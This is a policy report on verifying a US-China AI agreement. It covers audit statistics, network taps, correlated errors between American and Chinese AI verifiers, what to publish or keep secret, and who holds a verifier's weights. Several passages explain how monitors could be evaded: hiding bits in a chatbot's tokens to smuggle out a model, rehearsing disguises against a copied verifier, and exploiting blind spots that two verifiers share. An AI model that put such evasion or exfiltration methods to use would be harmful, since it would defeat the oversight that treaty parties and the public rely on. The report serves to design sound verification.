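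### What 300 or 10,000 audits would show

The 3/n rule from the first section applies to these audits. If 300 random audits find no violation, the inspecting state can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the traffic breaks the rules. After 10,000 clean audits, the limit is 0.03%. These percentages don't depend on the size of the data centre, so a huge site need not require more audits than a small one.

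A small percentage of requests can still be a lot of work. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.03% is roughly five million requests. A state that cheated only a few times would almost certainly escape detection, because 10,000 audits would cover about one request in 1.7 million.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The verifier in the reference case wrongly flags 2% of compliant cases. At that rate it would produce about six false alarms in 300 audits and 200 in 10,000, so the rule for a clean record would never apply. To expect fewer than one in 10,000 audits, the states would need a false alarm rate below 0.01%. Comparing hashes might achieve that, but an AI's judgement about what a user intended probably wouldn't.

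Missed violations matter less if the verifier misses them at random. If it overlooks a random 10% of violations, 10,000 clean audits put the upper limit on the violation rate at 0.033%, compared with 0.03% for a verifier that misses none. But if a state has a disguise that always works, more audits won't help detect the violations it hides.

### What remains untested

Cankaya published the draft to attract corrections, and it lists dozens of open questions. He designed the system mainly for inference, or using a finished model to answer requests. The reference case concerns training, which is much harder to monitor this way. Thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data during a training run, so the taps would have to either surround the whole cluster or sample its internal traffic. An audit would also have to repeat part of the training. For now, the design would be better at showing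 that a data centre declared for inference was not secretly training a model.

Even that depends on controlling every way out of the building. The taps at the boundary don't capture what happens inside, so China could run a forbidden job and try to smuggle out the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would block some of the ways to do this. It releases traffic on a fixed schedule and overwrites spare fields in the data with random numbers that both states generate together.

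The largest remaining gap is in the chatbot's answers. The rounding differences that can make two training runs diverge can also change the chatbot's choice of words when auditors repeat a calculation, so the auditors have to tolerate some mismatch. A cheat could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cheat who controlled every answer from 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could send 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repetition would close the gap, and it seems possible if the operator records the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the machine handled together. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software designed to give repeatable results on a large scale.

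Nobody has yet built and attacked the whole system. The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Others have built related equipment that reaches the higher speed, but not for two owners who distrust each other. Radio signals, power lines and sound could also carry data past the taps. Leaks to the inspecting state are harder to tolerate, because a few bits from the sealed room could matter.

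Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the building's boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. People are scarcer than money. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended a workshop on the subject in Berkeley, and that almost nobody in mainland China was working on verification for AI treaties. The Safe AI Forum's November paper has Chinese co-authors, which suggests that this may be changing.

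The system also can't find a data centre that nobody has declared. In the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, someone replying to a reader who raised this agreed that hidden sites were an important problem, but said they were outside the design's scope. The states would still need satellites, chip inventories and intelligence to look for hidden sites.

### States without analysts

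The United States and China can each afford to build a verifier, but most countries can't. Those countries would have the right to examine the data but not the means. The test-ban treaty offers such countries free help. Experts at the International Data Centre will analyse an event for a member that asks, and all members can see the result. The experts also help governments set up their own data centres.

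A small state in an AI agreement would probably have to borrow a verifier from the secretariat, the United States or China. If ten governments then announced the same verdict, they might all be relying on one or two models. This matters less in an agreement between two great powers, but other countries that host chips and cloud services would still want a way to judge accusations against companies on their territory.

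### Learning more than the agreement asks

Scientists use the test-ban network's data to study whale migration, climate change and the monsoon. Recordings good enough to detect explosions also contain whale sounds. Governments have little reason to object to this research, but they would object if a rival used monitoring data from their computers to work out when their next military AI system would be ready.

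Daley says that records of which chips are available, and when they fail, could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Daley adds that a rival could combine these records with power use, satellite images, job advertisements, scientific papers and shipments of parts to estimate when a laboratory will finish a model. Each piece might look harmless to the official who approves its release.

Daley's filterability requirement, that the compliance signal can be separated from the secret, is meant to prevent this. To meet it, the technical body would have to state what each monitoring method reveals beyond the agreed answer, test how much leaks when someone repeats queries or combines the results with other information, and limit how long anyone kept the data. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks, but only in six narrow tasks, not in a whole monitoring system. No such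 rule would stop intelligence services from drawing conclusions from other sources.

Sharing raw data can't meet this requirement unless the sensors leave out the secrets, as the cameras did under Open Skies. Once a rival has a copy at home, nobody else can see how it analyses the data. Cankaya's design comes much closer to meeting the requirement, because the data stay in the building and the inspected state sees everything that leaves. Some information would still escape; for instance, if each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes shows how busy the data centre is.

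Keeping old records creates a further conflict. Cankaya wants auditors to be able to re-examine them with better software, so that a state that cheats has to worry about detection methods that don't exist yet. But the inspected state would also have to worry that auditors could use the records to answer new questions. It could insist on approving any new software before it runs in the sealed room, or on deleting the records after a year, but either condition would also make an old violation easier to hide.

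## Testing whether two verifiers err independently

If the United States and China each run a verifier on the same data, either one may catch what the other misses, but only if the two fail on different cases. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two systems meant to be independent make the same error. A bad sensor can cause one because both verifiers read its data, but the verifiers can also misread good data in the same way.

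### What a second verifier adds

In the reference case, a verifier misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant runs. Suppose the American and Chinese verifiers both have these error rates and err independently, so that a mistake by one on a given run makes the other neither more nor less likely to be wrong about that run.

The states could treat a run as suspicious if either verifier raises an alarm. A violation then escapes only if both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But the chance that a compliant run sets off at least one false alarm rises to 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, so the states would make about eight false accusations a year instead of four.

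They could instead require both verifiers to raise an alarm. The chance of a false accusation falls to 0.02² = 0.04% per compliant run, or roughly one false accusation every twelve years. But a violation then escapes if either verifier misses it, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time.

These figures change a great deal if the errors overlap. Correlation measures this overlap, and is 0 when the verifiers err independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same cases. If each verifier misses a share p of violations and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss a share p² + r × p(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, or 5.5%, of violations, so when one verifier misses a violation, the other also misses it 55% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) derives a similar formula, a product of two error rates plus a term for their overlap,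 for one AI that writes code and another that checks it.

The table applies the same correlation to false alarms.

| Rule | Violations missed | False accusations a year |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 4.0 |
| Either alarm counts, independent errors | 1% | 7.8 |
| Either alarm counts, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.9 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 19% | 0.08 |
| Both must agree, correlation 0.5 | 14.5% | 2.0 |

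Correlated errors do the most harm to the rule that looked safest for an innocent state, which is to require alarms from both verifiers. That rule would produce about two false accusations a year, some 25 times as many as if the verifiers erred independently. Each would look unusually convincing because both verifiers had reported a violation.

The table also assumes that both states run their verifiers honestly. A cheating state could have its own verifier clear it every time. If the agreement required alarms from both verifiers before an accusation, that state would never be accused. If one alarm were enough, the rival's verifier could still catch it, though that verifier misses 10% of violations.

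### Separately written programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer compares the results and usually takes the majority answer. Software engineers hoped that the versions would err independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before it was run on a million random ones.

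Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such inputs. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. Others remembered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' mathematics rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them to correct.

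Errors can overlap like this without any copying, because some cases are hard for any verifier. Suppose one violation in five is well hidden, and each verifier misses half of those and none of the others. Each then misses 10% of all violations. Even if each misses a random half of the hidden violations, both miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of all violations, compared with the 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% expected if their errors were independent across all violations.

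In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of AI model, coding tool and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 trial cases. On 429 of the million random inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Much of the overlap came from one geometrical mistake. Many programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by drawing the circle through all three, though a smaller circle will sometimes contain them. The models included American ones and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the paper does not report separately how often Chinese and American models failed together.

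Combining programs still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times on average. About 68% of the groups never failed. In the rest, two members had the same fault, so voting did very little and each group failed about 416 times. Two national verifiers can't take a majority vote, so the states would need another way to settle a disagreement.

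*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit in a larger study, which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all three programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 27%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. No combination was more reliable than the best model alone.

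This evidence is mostly about coding, and nobody in these experiments was trying to make the programs fail. Reading incomplete logs from a hostile state is a different task. The experiments give good reason not to assume that two verifiers will err independently, but we can't use them to predict how correlated the verifiers' errors will be.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Both states would want to use their most capable models, which could make the verifiers' errors overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models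 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code. Their stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models and counted failures on the same test, whereas Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers.

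Judging answers is closer to a verifier's work, and research on AI models used as judges supports the more pessimistic view. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models chose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, no lower than the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. This is close enough to the 0.5 assumed above to make that assumption plausible. At a correlation of 0.42, two verifiers would both miss 4.8% of violations in the reference case.

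*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses such correlations to calculate how many independent votes a group of judges is equivalent to. For k judges with an average correlation r, the number is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. By the same formula, two verifiers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.33 independent votes.

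Each state might benefit more from a second, quite different system of its own than from more copies of its best model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones raised the number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83, though more independent votes did not always make the majority more accurate. Ghanem argues that conventional software with fixed rules can also restore independence for the faults it covers. For example, a simple program that compares electricity use with the declared computation would not share a language model's tendency to accept plausible explanations.

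### What American and Chinese verifiers could have in common

Models from rival countries may have learned from the same text. OpenAI's GPT-3 and a mathematics model that DeepSeek released in 2024 were both trained on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ghanem points out that buying from a different supplier does not remove this overlap. Nobody seems to have measured how it affects the way models interpret monitoring data. The overlap may matter less if each government trains its verifier further on its own secret examples.

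Developers also train models on the output of other models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. A model's origins may be hard to see from outside. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. National verifiers could also grow more alike over time. If a state trained its verifier on years of its rival's verdicts, the verifier would learn some of the rival's mistakes.

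The treaty text is the only influence that both verifiers are certain to share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives some idea of how strong that influence could be. In it, three language models judged 84 cases that another AI system had confidently got wrong using the same written criteria. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation is that the wording of the criteria led all four systems to the same answer.

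*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes an even more complete failure in software that compared two public catalogues of objects in orbit. The software computed each of seven totals by two methods and would not finish unless the results matched. All seven matched, but three were wrong. One was the number of objects that only one of the catalogues listed as still in orbit. Both methods gave 932, while Rovai's best later estimate is 220. Both methods had imported the same incorrect definitions of a catalogue's status codes. For example, the software treated two records of the Gemini 8 spacecraft as contradictory because one ended when the craft docked with another vehicle and the other recorded its landing.

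Rovai then asked three of Anthropic's Claude models to write an independent check of that total. Of 75 attempts, 72 again produced 932. Even with the catalogue's own definitions, the models repeated the error in 29 of 30 attempts. This is a single case with models from one company, but it shows a danger for treaties. If a treaty's text contains a loophole, such as counting each data centre separately, both verifiers may apply it faithfully, and their agreement will hide the problem.

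The two governments could look for such problems before building anything. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project whose engineers wrote two specifications independently and compared them mathematically before programming began. American and Chinese teams could each turn the treaty into precise rules without consulting the other, then examine every difference. That would expose ambiguous wording, but not a mistake both teams made.

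### A joint test

The states can measure the overlap by giving both verifiers the same cases. A workable procedure would have five steps:

1. Each state contributes compliant runs and staged violations, along with evidence of the right answers.
2. The secretariat changes names, dates and other identifying details and mixes the cases, so that neither state can recognise its own.
3. Both verifiers judge every case, and each state submits its verdicts before seeing the other's.
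4. The secretariat counts how often both were right, only one was wrong, or both were wrong, with separate counts for violations and compliant runs. It records "cannot tell" separately.
5. The states repeat the test with new cases whenever either verifier changes.

The secretariat should release only the totals, because case-by-case results would show each state what its rival's verifier misses. If neither state trusts the secretariat with the case-by-case results, a cryptographic protocol could compute the totals instead.

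Suppose the test includes 400 staged violations and produces these invented results:

| | Chinese verifier catches it | Chinese verifier misses it |
|---|---|---|
| American verifier catches it | 342 | 18 |
| American verifier misses it | 18 | 22 |

Each verifier misses 40 of the 400 violations, or 10%. Nogueira and colleagues calculate the overlap expected from independent errors by multiplying the two failure counts and dividing by the number of tests, which here gives 40 × 40 / 400 = 4. Both verifiers actually miss 22 of the same violations, 5.5 times as many as expected. This is far more than chance could explain and corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

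The overall agreement rate would be a poor substitute for this count. These verifiers agree on 91% of the violations, while two independent verifiers with the same error rates would agree on 82%. Much of the extra agreement consists of violations that both missed.

The joint count is essential when verifiers are updated, because both can improve without the pair catching any more violations. If each state improves its verifier until it catches the 18 violations that only the other one used to catch, each verifier's miss rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, and both governments can truthfully report that their verifier is much better. But both verifiers still miss the same 22 violations, and the second no longer catches anything the first misses.

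The states' test should also include many violations that experts have worked hard to hide. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, so a test made up of easy cases would make the verifiers look more independent than they are.

Such a test cannot measure very rare errors. To show that both verifiers wrongly flag the same compliant run less than 0.04% of the time, the rate that yields one false accusation in twelve years, the states would need about 7,500 compliant cases with no shared false alarm. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues more generally that, for software on which lives depend, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at extremely low failure rates.

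A cheating state can also practise on its own verifier and keep only the disguises that work. If the errors are independent, a disguise that fools its own verifier has a 10% chance of fooling the rival's. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 55%. The joint test would be more realistic if each state submitted disguises it knows can fool its own verifier, but doing so would show its rival how to cheat.

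## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

Almost everything the states could publish about a verifier would help a cheater as well as an honest examiner. The same is true of disguises submitted to a joint test. The states therefore have to decide separately whether to publish the specification, source code, hardware design, training recipe, training data, weights, test cases and detection limits (how small or well hidden a violation can be before the verifier stops finding it reliably).

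The states also have to decide whom to keep each item secret from. In an agreement between two rivals, the party most likely to evade verification is one of the verifier's owners. If China holds the model's weights because its engineers helped to train it, hiding the weights from the public won't stop China from studying them.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can't hide the design of a cipher machine for long once thousands of soldiers use it, but it can change the key in minutes. Publishing the design also lets outside experts find its faults.

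Some proposals for tracking and measuring nuclear warheads fit this principle well. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a "warhead passport" that adds a cryptographic record whenever a warhead moves. The owner proves that the move obeyed the treaty without revealing where the warhead is. The code is public and only the inventory is secret. The system combines American and Russian hash standards, so neither side has to rely on the other's.

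*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a system that uses a piece of plutonium like an encryption key. Inspectors pass neutrons through both the warhead and this "encrypting filter", so they learn only about the two combined. The owner can publish the method as long as the filter stays secret.

### A trained model has no separate key

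*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to learned models. It advises defenders to assume that an attacker knows how the whole defence works. Defenders may still keep a small secret, but it should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

A verifier's weights are poorly suited to being kept secret because they are large and hard to replace. A typical cipher key is only 32 bytes long, and a computer can generate a new one almost instantly. Replacing a set of weights means training and testing another model, which may have the same blind spots if it learns from the same examples. A state can also learn a little about how the model judges from every verdict on its own runs.

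Researchers have tried to protect models with a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) adds a secret component and assumes that the attacker knows the rest of the system, including the training data. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before the model processes it, but changing the key means retraining the model, which for a treaty verifier would also mean repeating the tests. Both methods assume that the attacker never obtains the secret, which is hard to guarantee if the attacker owns the building where the machine runs.

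### Rehearsing evasion in private

Any state that holds the weights, whether or not it has left the agreement, can test disguises at home until one passes. Failed tests use only some computing time and stay secret, whereas a single failure in a real inspection could expose the state.

A state that can rehearse cheating against the verifier can exploit even very rare errors. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. But a state that could run a thousand trials a second would complete a billion in under 12 days, even if it chose them at random. In practice it would learn from each failed attempt and search much faster.

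Most research measuring this problem uses pictures. An attacker alters a picture's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model misidentifies it. Developers can harden a model by including such pictures in its training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 hardened models published between 2018 and 2024. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model correctly identified 93.6% of ordinary pictures but only 75.28% of altered ones. The 98 models facing the same attack averaged 87% on ordinary pictures and 53% on altered ones.

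Hardening also makes models worse at their normal work. Those 98 models scored on average about 7.6 percentage points lower on ordinary pictures than unhardened models of the same or similar design. The acceptable loss for a verifier would be much smaller, because most of its accusations in the reference case are already false.

Making a model more capable doesn't solve the problem either. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to play against KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. Their programs won more than 97% of games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts could learn the trick. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network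 design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

Language models may be even harder to protect. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that after a decade of work, researchers have not solved even the problem of pictures slightly altered to fool a model. An attacker can write almost anything to a language model, and the defender often can't define what counts as a successful attack. Newer models resist typical attacks better, but Rando and colleagues see little progress against the worst ones.

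A verifier would be easier to defend than a chatbot in some ways. It would have only three possible verdicts, so the states could say exactly what counts as fooling it. They could also require logs in a fixed format, and an evader would have to make its false logs agree with electricity readings and chip inventories. These limits should help, but no experiment has measured how much.

Hiding a verifier's weights makes rehearsal harder but doesn't prevent it, because an evader can practise on a substitute model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks developed on substitutes across 181 image models. The attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both hardened or both unhardened. Against unhardened CIFAR-10 models, unhardened substitutes reduced accuracy by about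 49 percentage points more than the best hardened one. Against hardened targets, even the least effective hardened substitute had an advantage of about 5 points over unhardened ones. Announcing that a verifier is hardened could therefore help an evader choose a substitute.

Secrecy offers only limited protection, though, because a disguise that a state has rehearsed on its own verifier might fool its rival's too. The attack on KataGo, for example, also beat other superhuman Go programs without any adjustment.

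### What the states could hide instead

Keeping test cases secret stops developers from training the verifier to pass those tests without otherwise improving it. Secret tests may also reveal a weakness before an evader exploits it. But a state that has the verifier's weights can write its own test cases and use them to practice evasion, even if the official ones are secret.

The random choice of which runs to audit is closer to a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, because knowing how a system makes its random choices doesn't reveal the next one. Suppose a state has a disguise that always fools the verifier but never fools human inspectors, who fully examine a random 10% of declared runs. A state that cheats once has a 10% chance of being caught. If it cheats seven times, the chance rises to 52%. Audits at this rate would discourage repeated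 cheating much more than a single decisive violation.

The states could also use several models and disclose only some of them. As with two national verifiers, a disguise that fooled the disclosed models could still fail against the hidden ones, provided they did not share too many of the same errors. Fenaux and colleagues find that mixing defences, and hiding which one is in use, can make attacks less successful.

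If a hidden model flags a violation, the accused state can claim that its rival rigged the model. The inspecting state could hand over the model's hash in advance, which would later prove that the model existed before the accusation. It could also treat the model's alarm only as grounds for an inspection. Separately built national verifiers already offer the protection of a hidden model, as long as each state keeps its own weights secret.

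### Princeton's open hardware

Designers of equipment for measuring warheads have published a good deal. *Information Protection & Information Barriers*, a reading list from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, includes dozens of papers from weapons laboratories, one of which is a vulnerability assessment. The UK-Norway Initiative released the software and circuit diagrams for its information barrier.

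In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Princeton researchers Kütt and Glaser (2019) built an information barrier using a computer simple enough to inspect, the Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has only 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip, worked out its whole circuit and built a larger working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser also argue that nobody in the 1970s could have planned a backdoor for inspection software that didn't yet exist.

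The machine compares an item's gamma rays with a template, a stored measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine. It sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count for the item in range i and Tᵢ is the count in the template. A large result means that the two items differ. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, so one person could read all of it.

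Kütt and Glaser used small radioactive sources instead of warheads. Cobalt-60 represented the genuine item, and cobalt-60 with a little caesium-137 represented the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the results fell into two clearly separate groups. By the 3/n rule, each error rate is below about 2% for these two sources. The experiment showed that a very simple computer can process the measurements well enough to detect a small difference.

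It did not prove that the chip in the machine matched the known circuit. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate this by examining the chip with X-ray microscopes or confirming its age. Even a matching circuit might not be enough, because someone can manipulate hardware below the level of a transistor (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020, *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*). The two sides would also have to negotiate how large a difference to allow and find a safe place for the template, which would contain weapons secrets.

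The 6502 is too slow to run a large AI model. A model that uses a trillion weights needs about a trillion multiplications to produce one token. The 6502 runs at about a million clock ticks a second, so each token would take almost 12 days even if the chip could do one multiplication per tick, which it can't. But a chip this simple could filter the verifier's output so that only the three permitted verdicts get out.

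### Published code still needs an owner

Open-source software can contain a backdoor too. In March 2024 the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that some logins on his computer took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression program. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years gaining the trust of its volunteer maintainer before adding a backdoor. Part of the malicious code was in the downloadable packages but not in the public repository, where reviewers would normally have looked. Openness helped Freund find the cause, but only after the backdoor had reached some users.

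The owners of a verifier would likewise have to show that the machine runs the published code, and whether they can depends on who controls the machine. Outsiders would learn even less from published weights than from ordinary code, because nobody can tell what a model does by reading its weights. They could test the model, or retrain it if they also had the training recipe, the data and enough chips.

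Somebody must also repair faults, adapt the software to new equipment and review proposed changes. A treaty verifier would have two main users, either of which might prefer to exploit a fault rather than report it, whereas a popular program has many users who want it to work. The agreement would therefore have to fund maintainers and outside reviewers instead of relying on volunteers.

### Why inspectors hide detection limits

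Publishing a detection limit helps a state cheat just below it. Suppose inspectors can detect a hidden job only when it uses more than 5% of a data centre's power. A state that knows this can use 4%. If it knows only that the limit is somewhere between 1% and 10%, it has to stay below 1% to be sure of avoiding detection. Intelligence services have another reason for secrecy, because a precise limit can reveal which satellite, sensor or informant they rely on.

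But a government that hides its limits makes it harder to persuade anyone that the agreement works. Daley draws on the long dispute over muffling nuclear tests in underground cavities, a technique Washington accuses China of using. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and treated any remaining chance of it as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

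### Secret methods, published conclusions

Daley proposes testing the system "without publishing an evasion manual". The states would agree beforehand which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who paid for the work and have an independent team repeat it. Some tests could be public, while a security-cleared or jointly trusted panel would run the sensitive ones and publish only its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

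For example, the panel might report that the verifier missed 24 of 300 disguised violations, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 12%. A legislator could judge whether that miss rate was good enough, and an evader would not learn which 24 disguises had worked. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of disguise the panel had thought to try.

Both governments, including the intelligence services that gave the panel their knowledge of evasion, would have to trust it. AI companies would have to trust it with records of their training runs. Legislators and other countries would have to believe conclusions they could not fully check. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so a few dozen sceptics could block one. Daley accepts that the scheme fails if the parties distrust the panel, how it protects their information, or how it describes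 the results.

Secrecy could also hide poor work. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed robustness tests can invalidate any certification based on them, and Rando and colleagues add that secrecy prevents rigorous outside testing. A second cleared team could repeat the work, but then more people would know how to fool the verifier. If the panel includes American and Chinese experts, each country's members could take the successful disguises home. Experts from other countries would reduce that risk only if both rivals trusted them and their governments.

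Rival states have run sensitive tests together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and Bucknall and colleagues credit the project with helping arms control agreements progress. But a list of the AI verifier's failures would directly help a state that wanted to cheat, whereas knowing how to measure an explosion doesn't make it much easier to hide one.

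### A decision for each item

The starting points in this table assume that either state might cheat and that both can afford to rehearse.

| Item | What outsiders could check | What an evader would learn | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether the rules match the treaty and leave loopholes | Which conduct the rules fail to cover | Publish, so that others find the loopholes too |
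| Source code | Whether the software follows the specification | Any faults that reviewers have missed | Publish after both states have reviewed it |
| Hardware design | Whether the design could leak secrets or alter a verdict, but not whether the real machine matches it | Where to tamper with the machine | Publish for simple parts; makers of advanced chips will probably refuse |
| Training recipe | With the data and enough chips, whether training produces the agreed weights | How to build a substitute for practice | Share between the owners of a joint verifier; publish an outline |
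| Training data | Whether examples are wrong, one-sided or planted | Which disguises the verifier has and hasn't seen | Publish harmless examples; protect real logs and intelligence |
| Weights | How the verifier judges cases that outsiders invent | Whether a disguise works, before using it | Keep secret, and assume that any state holding them will rehearse |
| Test cases | Whether the tests were fair and difficult | Which disguises the testers considered | Keep secret while in use; publish old cases if they no longer reveal a weakness |
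| Detection limits | Whether the verifier is good enough for the treaty | How small or well hidden a violation must be | Publish overall error rates with their uncertainty; protect the limits for particular disguises |

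## Holding the weights

If the states keep the verifier's weights secret, somebody has to hold them. Custody means physical and cryptographic control over the weights and the machines that run them. It should prevent theft, because a cheat with a copy can practice evading detection, and tampering, because an altered model might judge a violation to be compliant. It should also ensure that the verifier is running the version the states approved when it reaches a verdict.

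Preventing theft of the weights, detecting changes to them, and confirming which model is loaded may each require a separate measure. A safe makes theft harder but doesn't show what is on the disk inside. A hash reveals changes to the file, but it doesn't reveal copying, which leaves the file unchanged. A machine could also store the approved file and report the correct hash while loading a different model from another disk.

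### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who could steal the weights | How the other side could spot a changed model | What could make the weights unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy for each state | Both rivals already have them | Compare hashes, or repeat a case on its own copy | Almost nothing |
| One copy with a neutral host | The host, or anyone who breaks in | Inspect the host's machines | A fire, or a dispute with the host |
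| Encrypted weights, with the key split among several holders | Enough holders acting together, or whoever controls the machine once they unlock it | Check the hash at each unlocking | Too many lost or withheld shares |
| A sealed machine in the inspected state's facility | The inspected state | Check the seals, and ask the chip to prove what it is running | Damage, or the inspected state cutting the power |
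| Public weights | Everybody already has them | Compare the published hash with the machine's file, though another model may be running | Almost nothing |

Giving both states full copies of the weights is worst for secrecy but makes substitution easiest to catch, because either state can run a disputed case on its own copy and see whether it gets the same verdict. This works for sensor data they share, but not for logs that the inspected state refuses to release.

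If a neutral host holds the weights, neither rival has a copy, but both have a reason to break in. Harack and colleagues report that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. One of their designs uses keys from both rivals to encrypt everything that leaves the building, so neither could read a stolen file alone. They also suggest using several neutral sites in different jurisdictions.

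Secret logs limit how the states can hold the weights, because the verifier has to run where the logs are kept, on a machine that the inspected state could tamper with for years. The states can still split a key between them so that the machine can't start without both.

### Splitting a key

The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret in 1979. The states would first encrypt the weights, then store copies of the encrypted file in many places and split only the key. Here is how the method works with a small number as the secret and any three of five shares enough to recover it:

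1. Take the secret, 42, and choose two random numbers, here 5 and 3. They define the curve f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x².
2. Calculate f(1) to f(5), dividing each result by 101 and keeping only the remainder. (The divisor has to be a prime number larger than the secret.) The five shares are 50, 64, 84, 9 and 41.
3. Give one share to each holder, then destroy the secret and the two random numbers.
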